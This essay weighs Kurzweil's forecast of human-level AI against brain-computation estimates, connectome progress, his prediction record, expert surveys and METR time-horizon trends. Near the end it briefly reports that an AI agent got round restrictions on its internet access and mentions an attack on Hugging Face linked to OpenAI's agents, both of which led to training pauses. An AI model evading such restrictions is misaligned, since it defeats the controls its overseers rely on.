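Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines Adam, who must decide whether doctors should keep treating his comatose father. Adam follows the advice of an app trained on ethics journals, and sleeps easily. Using an app to work out a mortgage would be sensible, but Sparrow thinks Adam has hardly thought about his decision at all. The decision is still Adam's, and so is any remorse. Sparrow argues that a machine's decisions cannot be its own in this way, because we cannot make sense of the idea that guilt could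 blight its life. He concludes that no collection of ethical claims could teach a machine to be ethical, which contradicts the causal reading. His example is less convincing as an argument against taking moral advice from machines, because Adam could have made the same mistake by blindly obeying a wise friend.

Functionalists hold that what matters is how a system's states work together to produce its behaviour, not how they feel. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defends such a view. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any particular feeling of wanting. A machine could similarly want a stranger to be well, treat her injury as a reason to help and change its plan when the facts changed. Semler also points out that people sometimes do what is right regardless of how it makes them feel.

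Véliz can reply that everyone in such examples has felt some pain, even if not the pain in question. Semler admits the claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. If Semler is right, a machine that reliably acted well for good reasons would have the moral intelligence Kurzweil predicted, whereas on Véliz's view it would be an exceptionally safe tool without moral intelligence.

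Semler and Véliz also disagree about responsibility. Semler thinks a machine without feelings could deserve blame, while Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because the robot does not value freedom. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots that could cope with human social life could also make choices and act intentionally, which would make punishing them less absurd. Véliz worries that treating machines as moral agents would let the people who build and use them escape blame. After the attack on Hugging Face, a US senator opened an investigation into OpenAI rather than its agents.

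## The argument from exponential growth

Kurzweil gave moral judgement and moral conduct no dates of their own. His dates are for human intelligence as a whole, and he derives them from an argument about computing power and brain research:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially.
2. At that rate, affordable computers will match the brain's capacity in a year that anyone can calculate.
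3. Brain scanning will reveal the brain's methods, and engineers will turn them into software.
4. Hardware and methods together will give machines human intelligence by the end of the 2020s.

If one of the premises is false, the conclusion could still be true, because machines might get there by another route.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Kurzweil expects computing power to keep growing because each generation of technology helps to build the next, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) adds that better computers attract more investment, which speeds up progress further.

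The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, puts this into equations. *V* is the computing power that a unit of money buys, *W* is knowledge of how to build computers, and *t* is time. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

*V* = *c*₁*W*
d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Putting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. The solution is exponential growth,

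*W* = *W*₀ *e*^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*),

where *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. His historical figures, in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, show computer speed per dollar doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

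The curve he fitted to these data implies that $1,000 bought about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations a second in 2000. Reaching 10¹⁶, his estimate of the brain's capacity, requires a four-millionfold increase, or about 22 doublings (2²² ≈ 4.2 million). With one doubling a year, $1,000 would buy that capacity in 2022, close to his own date of about 2023. With one every two years, it would take until 2044.

### How much the brain computes

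In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplication:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶.

The 2005 appendix uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does. Simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹, a thousand times as much.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later consulted more than 30 experts on the question for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. Kurzweil's estimate is within this range, though it is ten times the figure Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

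These estimates differ by orders of magnitude because nobody knows how much of the brain's biology matters for thinking. The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second comes from counting signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. The low end assumes 10¹³ signals a second and one calculation for each, and the high end assumes 10¹⁵ signals and 100 calculations for each. The true requirement could be higher if chemical processes inside neurons also contribute to thinking, or lower if software can produce the same results with fewer calculations. Researchers can also take the computing power machines use to imitate one part of the brain and scale it up to the whole, but other parts may work differently.

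Kurzweil argues that even a large error in the estimate would shift his dates by only a few years. A thousandfold error is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), so it would shift the dates by ten years if computing power doubles every year, or by 20 years if it doubles every two years. The dates therefore depend heavily on how fast computing power grows.

### Checking the hardware dates

In 2005, Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010, which he estimated would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Japan's K computer was the first to pass that speed on the standard test, in November 2011, so his forecast was very close.

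Kurzweil was less accurate about cheap computers. He expected machines the size of a personal computer to match the brain's computing power by 2020, and $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. In 2020, according to Carlsmith, an Nvidia V100 processor performed about 10¹⁴ calculations a second and cost about $10,000. That is 10¹³ calculations a second for $1,000, a thousandth of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain.

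Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ calculations a second with standard 32-bit numbers. Nvidia also advertises about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ with four-bit numbers, which are much less precise but good enough for some AI work. The card's price was about $1,100 in 2000 dollars. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 should buy about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2025, so the card falls short by a factor of about 500 with standard numbers and 16 with four-bit ones.

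The standard figure still represents about 15 doublings since 2000, or one every 20 months. Computing power per dollar kept growing exponentially, but more slowly than Kurzweil expected and without the acceleration that double exponential growth requires. If 10¹⁵ four-bit calculations are enough to match the brain, his forecast was off by only a few years.

### Mapping the brain

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil expected scientists to understand in detail how every region of the brain works within two decades, by about 2025. A few years earlier, in *The Singularity*, a talk published by the website Edge, he had called 30 years a conservative estimate.

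Neuroscientists are nowhere near this. They have complete *connectomes*, maps of all the neurons and their connections, for a few small animals. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and an adult fruit fly about 140,000, while a human has about 86 billion, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025). The report also notes that nobody has yet recorded the activity of any animal's entire brain neuron by neuron.

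*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (2025) puts the cost of mapping a neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm connectome, published in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. That is a 165-fold fall in about 40 years, or a halving roughly every five years. Kurzweil expected much faster progress because he believed the resolution and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling every year.

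At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to about $86 billion. But for that to happen, the cost per neuron would have to fall another hundredfold in about five years.

Much of the expense comes from checking the maps. Software traces each neuron through a stack of microscope images, and people then correct its mistakes. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the map by hand another $7–21 billion. In one study of human brain tissue, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter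 for the AI transition?*. That is a year's full-time work for about 150 million people. Better software is quickly reducing this work, so AI may produce the brain maps that Kurzweil thought AI would need.

Even a complete map would not explain how a brain works. Researchers have had the worm's connectome for decades, but in 2020 Carlsmith found that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. He also describes how Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple computer chip from the 1970s. They could observe and alter every part of the chip, but the methods did not meaningfully explain how it processes information. Engineers already knew exactly how the chip worked, so the experiment suggests that better data alone might not reveal how the brain works.

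The main barrier to better brain models is a lack of experimental data, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2025 the Allen Institute, a research organisation, and its partners announced a detailed simulation of a mouse's whole cortex at rest. They ran it on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second, 40 times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that simulating a human brain is probably a few decades away.

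### Software from another source

Developers produced capable software anyway, mainly by training neural networks on recorded data instead of copying the brain. Brain research had some influence, though. For example, the networks that transformed image recognition drew partly on studies of the visual cortex in cats.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil suggested training neural networks to understand language, an approach closer to the one that worked. He expected computers to read on their own by the 2010s, and then to read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. But he thought copying the brain was the "most compelling scenario", and he based the timetable in his 2005 book on that approach.

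Cheap computing was essential to the route that worked. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token. For the largest Llama 3 model, that gives

6 × 405 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations.

The K computer, which matched Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity, would have needed about 115 years to train one large AI model. Developers could train models this large because computing became cheaper and they spent far more on it, as Kurzweil's equations allow. But his comparison with the brain covered only the computing power needed to run an intelligent program, and training one can take vastly more.

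| Step | Kurzweil's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's capacity | By 2010 | 2011, using his estimate of 10¹⁶ |
| A machine the size of a personal computer does so | By 2020 | Missed on his estimate; arguably reached by 2025 on Carlsmith's |
| Scientists understand every brain region in detail | About 2025 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Engineers have effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Very capable models, trained on records and by practice |
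| Computers pass the Turing test | End of the 2020s | Passed in five-minute versions; his wager is still open |

A correct prediction is not always evidence for the reasoning behind it. Suppose you expect a friend on Thursday because her train is due then. The train is cancelled, but she gets a lift and arrives that day anyway. Her arrival is no evidence that the trains are reliable. Kurzweil deserves more credit, because the growth of computing power was essential to what happened. The outcome supports a weaker argument, that once computing is cheap enough, people will find some way to make machines intelligent.

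This weaker argument doesn't give a date, because nobody can calculate how long it will take to find a way. It also doesn't imply that machines will gain every ability on Kurzweil's list. A faithful working copy of a human brain should have human emotional and moral abilities along with the rest, but a machine trained on records and by practice may lack any ability it can't learn that way.

### The complexity brake

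In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that understanding intelligence would get harder as scientists learned more. They wrote that deeper study of natural systems typically requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, and called this the "complexity brake" (quoted in Walsh, 2016, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*).

Kurzweil's main answer is that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because it has to fit in the human genome. In the 2001 essay, he put the genome at about a billion bytes, most of them redundant. That leaves about 100 million bytes for the brain's initial design, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time. He also pointed out that the same patterns recur throughout each brain region, so researchers would not need to study every connection separately.

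A short set of instructions can still produce something very hard to understand. The code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the model, and researchers struggle to work out how the model works even though they can inspect every parameter. Similarly, Kurzweil says that contact with the world makes a brain more than ten million times as complex as its initial design. Allen and Greaves were therefore right that understanding the brain would be slow. But developers have built capable language models without understanding how they work, so the complexity brake has held back AI less than Allen and Greaves expected.

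### S-curves and milestones

Nothing physical can grow exponentially for ever. Growth usually follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off near a limit. The physicist Theodore Modis has argued that Kurzweil mistakes the early part of such a curve for endless exponential growth.

The two are almost impossible to tell apart at first. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts out growing at nearly the same rate but has a limit of 1,000:

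| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

Kurzweil accepts that each particular technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one nears its limit, another takes over. He says this has already happened four times in computing, as engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls this a "cascade of S-curves". Kurzweil expected that by 2019 engineers would be unable to shrink transistors any further and would move on to three-dimensional circuits. This is a good answer to the claim that exponential growth must stop when one technology reaches its limit. But four past replacements do not guarantee that the next will arrive on time, and since 2000 computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than he forecast.

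Another problem is that people know more about recent events and tend to list more of them when choosing historical milestones. Kurzweil plots major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web to show that progress has always accelerated. The gaps between them shrink steadily, from billions of years to about a decade. But if a historian picks events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, each gap is half the one before, and history seems to speed up towards the present. A historian in the year 1000 who chose events in the same way would have seen history speed up towards that year instead.

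Kurzweil replies that the same trend appears in 15 lists from different sources, including Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He also uses Modis's own analysis, which grouped the events on these lists into 28 milestones. Combining the lists removes disagreements about exact dates, but not a shared bias towards recent events. However, Kurzweil calculated his dates for AI from data on computers, not from the milestones.

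### Diminishing returns

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that improvements in AI often get smaller as researchers use up the easy ideas. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds a fixed limit, as in

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

A system could then improve itself for ever without becoming more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

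A small change to Kurzweil's equation shows why this matters. Suppose knowledge grows at the rate

d*W*/d*t* = *cW*ᵃ.

When *a* is 1, as Kurzweil assumes, growth is exponential. If *W* starts at 1 and *c* is 1, *W* reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time. When *a* is 1/2, each addition to knowledge speeds growth by less than the one before, and *W* reaches only 36. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* covers values of *a* above 1, which make growth faster than exponential, but not values below 1. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects. If one new idea doubles a chip's speed and another triples it, the two together make the chip six times as fast.

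The history of computer chips supports both sides. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a trend called Moore's law. But Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated in 2020 that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth stayed exponential because companies greatly increased their research effort, which they cannot keep doing forever.

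Walsh argues mainly against the Singularity. In 2016 he still expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, so his argument counts much more against Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 than against the prediction that machines will match people.

### A story of inevitability

Fisher and Severini object that the law of accelerating returns is more than a summary of data. Kurzweil extends it back to the first atoms and forward to a universe filled with intelligence, and calls this outcome our "destiny". They see this as a belief that history has a direction and purpose, which a graph of computer prices could not establish.

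Fisher and Severini also point to a predecessor, the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he used the growth of coal production to propose a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal production did not keep doubling, and the date has passed.

Kurzweil acknowledges that people make the choices behind the trend. In the 2001 essay, he says that every point on his graphs represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and finds it remarkable that such chaos produces smooth curves. In the Edge talk, he compares ethical debates about new technology to stones in a stream, with the water flowing around them.

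Smooth trends can emerge from many separate decisions, but a trend can also continue because people expect it to. Randy Isaac of IBM described Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. If chip companies plan for a doubling every two years because they expect their rivals to do the same, the trend could end when they stop investing.

Someone can accept Kurzweil's data on computers without believing that the universe has a destiny. His forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2023 could be tested, and it was too optimistic. His claim that a new technology will always take over when an old one reaches its limit is much harder to test, because he can answer any delay by saying that the new technology is still coming.

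## Forecasts and how far to trust them

Kurzweil's prediction can't be proved wrong without a deadline. The end of 2045, four decades after the book, is a fair one because few people would stretch "several decades" much further and he expects human-level machines before then. If machines still fall short of the standard for any of the five parts at the end of 2045, the prediction is false, however good they are at the rest.

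The prediction requires all five parts to come true, so it is less likely than any one of them. Suppose each part has an 80% chance of coming true by 2045. If the parts were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. One general system could supply several abilities at once, so the real chance would probably be higher, but it could not exceed 80%.

### Kurzweil's record

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made detailed predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected them to come true within a few years. Earlier in 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had counted only 108 predictions in the 1999 book and judged 102 of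 them entirely or essentially correct.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, asked other people to do the scoring. They divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements. Nine volunteers, who had answered appeals on the forum LessWrong and on Reddit (*Assessing Kurzweil*), judged them in random order and accepted anything that had come true by 2011. Stuart Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. The table gives the share of judgements in each category, with the 2019 figures from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

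| Judgement | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

A separate group of volunteers judged the predictions for 2009 more harshly, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false (*Assessing Kurzweil*). Their result is less reliable because they did not assess the predictions in random order.

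Much of the disagreement with Kurzweil comes from the loose wording of his predictions. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and counted this as correct because people carried smartphones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also stood by his claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use by 2009, but an IEEE Spectrum article cites a market forecast that, outside computer memory, such chips would make up only about 6% of the market even by 2015. According to the article, many of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost impossible to refute.

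The volunteers' percentages are also inexact. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be used for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the failed prediction also produced an easy success. Many of the other statements depend on the same assumptions about computers and would fail together.

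Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% a good score for Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, because many of them were specific. They are more worried by the gap between that score and the one Kurzweil gave himself, since someone who counts nearly every prediction as a success will not learn much from his mistakes. They recommend paying more attention to his model of exponential growth in computing than to his personal judgement. His predictions for 2019 scored 24%, which is much less impressive.

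Some of Kurzweil's clearest failures were predictions about virtual reality. He expected that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images good enough to make people think the caller was in the room, and that fully convincing simulated touch would be widely available. He also expected computers to use carbon nanotube circuits, but manufacturers still use silicon. He did better on software, including speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed this pattern and thought Kurzweil mainly overestimated how much hardware and biology would change.

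That pattern slightly favours the prediction about human abilities, which is mostly about software. Some of the failed forecasts were also about what people would choose to use, which doesn't affect whether a machine has an ability. Lessons, for example, could have moved online long before 2020, but most schools didn't want this and changed only when the pandemic forced them to.

Some of his predictions may also be late rather than wrong. If everything arrives ten years later than he expected, his date for human-level AI moves from 2029 to 2039, still before the 2045 deadline. If everything takes twice as long as he expected in 1999, the wait grows from 30 years to 60 and the date moves to 2059, after the deadline.

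### Always about twenty years away

Other people's predictions of human-level AI have an even worse record. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions made since 1950. Of the 62 by experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern.

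Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the idea that predictors like to put AI about 20 years away than for the popular explanation that researchers expect it just in time to save them from death. A date 20 years away is soon enough to make predictors' work seem important, but far enough off that nobody will prove them wrong while it matters to their careers. Of the 55 predictions tested against the popular explanation, only 12 fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

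Experts usually develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback daily, but nobody has yet seen human-level AI arrive. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", a known amount of work, from "insight", a new idea. People can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but not how long insight will take. Anyone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive from computer speeds alone is assuming that no new insights are needed.

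The evidence that experts habitually predict AI about 20 years ahead is fairly weak. Only about a third of their predictions fell in the range, and Armstrong had to convert vague statements such as "during this century" into single years. Kurzweil's 2005 prediction also fell in the range, since 2029 was then 24 years away. But he has kept the same date since, so his prediction can soon be checked.

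### Surveys and forecasting sites

Müller and Bostrom (2025) report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that the experts they surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. Current expert surveys give similar dates, although more than a decade has passed.

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 1,580 researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In the 2016 survey, the date was 2061. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers also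 predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of AI experts and also *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on other forecasting questions. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If so, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The condition matters, because if half of the 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is only about

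0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

By that estimate, Kurzweil is more likely to miss the 2045 deadline than to meet it. The AI Impacts survey suggests the opposite.

Anyone can make forecasts on Metaculus, which has two main questions about AGI. For "weakly general AI", one system must pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learn an old video game. The criteria for the "first general AI system" are harder. It must pass a two-hour Turing test with questioners who try to expose the machine, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and be able to physically assemble a complicated model car.

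| Forecaster | Milestone | People and date | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Machines could do every occupation | Same survey | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
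| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |

The two AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart and hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that did every task better than people could do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why the gap is so large. They found the same problem in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts noted that individual researchers disagreed a great deal that year.

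Definitions and wording therefore matter at least as much as the choice of experts. The gap between the two AI Impacts questions is more than twice the range of the other forecasts in the table, which run from 2028 to 2050. We can't say exactly how much of that range comes from definitions, because the groups also answered at different times and knew different things.

In a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This counts against the idea that more text and larger networks will be enough. But someone could give that answer and still expect new methods to produce AGI by 2045, and respondents may have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning for reasoning was a current approach.

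None of these headline questions mentions emotional or moral ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers both indirectly, because an excellent therapist needs emotional intelligence and an excellent judge needs moral judgement. Even a machine that did every task better than people might lack moral motivation.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts on AI cannot have a track record of predicting AGI. Their record on nearer questions suggests that many of them are too cautious. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026 stands, AI helped to solve one of these problems within two years of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute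 has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Extending a trend

Forecasters can rely less on opinion by extending a measured trend. METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, are the most popular choice. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the time needed to reach a target is

*d* × log₂(target ÷ starting value).

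Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching a horizon that long would take log₂(2,000 ÷ 12) ≈ 7.4 more doublings. In METR's long-run trend, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Recent estimates of the doubling time from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are close to four months.

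| Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 80%, if this takes two more doublings | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |

An error in the starting value makes little difference. If the 12 hours were 20% too high, the dates would move by only a third of a doubling time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites similar projections, which it calls tentative, that AI will automate AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

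All of these dates are long before 2045, so the choice of doubling time hardly matters for Kurzweil's prediction. It matters much more whether a machine that could do year-long tasks of the kind METR measures would also have the other abilities on his list. A program can grade most of METR's tasks, and progress on such tasks does not show how well a model will comfort a widow or resist a bribe. On MoReBench, for example, skill at mathematics and programming did not predict good moral reasoning.

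The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, has a similar limitation because no point on the scale marks human ability. The best score rose from about 142 in December 2024 to 167 in September 2026, or about 14 or 15 points a year, and another year at that rate would bring it to about 181. Extending the line still doesn't show when machines will match people, and the index cannot reflect abilities that its benchmarks don't test.

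### AI that does AI research

These trends could speed up if AI takes over AI research. Kurzweil's equations already assume that computers help build better computers, but until recently people did nearly all the thinking. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its own software. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour.

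Anthropic rates its research work on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). It estimates that more than 90% of the work is at level 3 ("AI collaborates") or above. In August 2026 it estimated that Claude led 26% of the work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and because it sells AI, it has an interest in impressive figures.

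Having 5.7 times as much effort from agents does not make research 5.7 times as fast. Some of that effort may be wasted, and researchers still have to wait for experiments that need scarce computers. Suppose coding and analysis take up 80% of a project and waiting for experiments takes the other 20%. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes

0.8 ÷ 10 + 0.2 = 0.28

of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if coding and analysis took no time at all, it could go only five times as fast.

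Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees mostly expected AI to progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers can see unpublished results, but they also work among people who have staked their careers on rapid progress.

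AI research is unusually well suited to automation because it is done on computers and has many clear measures of success. Machines could therefore take it over long before they match people at work that is harder to measure. They might then find ways to learn the remaining abilities faster, but they would still need a way to tell good moral judgement from bad, which faster programming does not provide.

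### Money, power and chips

Spending on computers cannot keep growing at its present rate for long. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a count by Tom's Hardware. Another five years of such growth would bring the total to

$725 billion × 1.77⁵ ≈ $12.6 trillion a year,

which is more than a tenth of what the whole world produces. Investors would need enormous returns to pay for that.

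Electricity is another limit. Epoch AI's list of AI data centres in September 2026 put the largest, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that supplies of power and chips would allow training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by 2030, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest Llama 3 model needed. If so, training runs could keep growing rapidly for several more years. After that, companies could build only as fast as suppliers add power stations and chip factories, so progress would depend more on better methods.

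### The pauses of 2026

Developers also slowed their own training in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI stopped other training involving tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

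Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics wrote that safety was becoming a more immediate constraint on developing leading models, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article. According to the same report, the heads of both companies were open to a slower pace. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, the pauses were voluntary, competitors could carry on, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

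Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect a forecast that covers decades. If capabilities double every four months, a three-month halt delays progress by less than one doubling. A long pause by international agreement would have a larger effect, and survey forecasts may not account for one. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science would continue undisrupted. If its latest date of 2042 is right under that assumption, a four-year pause would move that date past Kurzweil's 2045 deadline.
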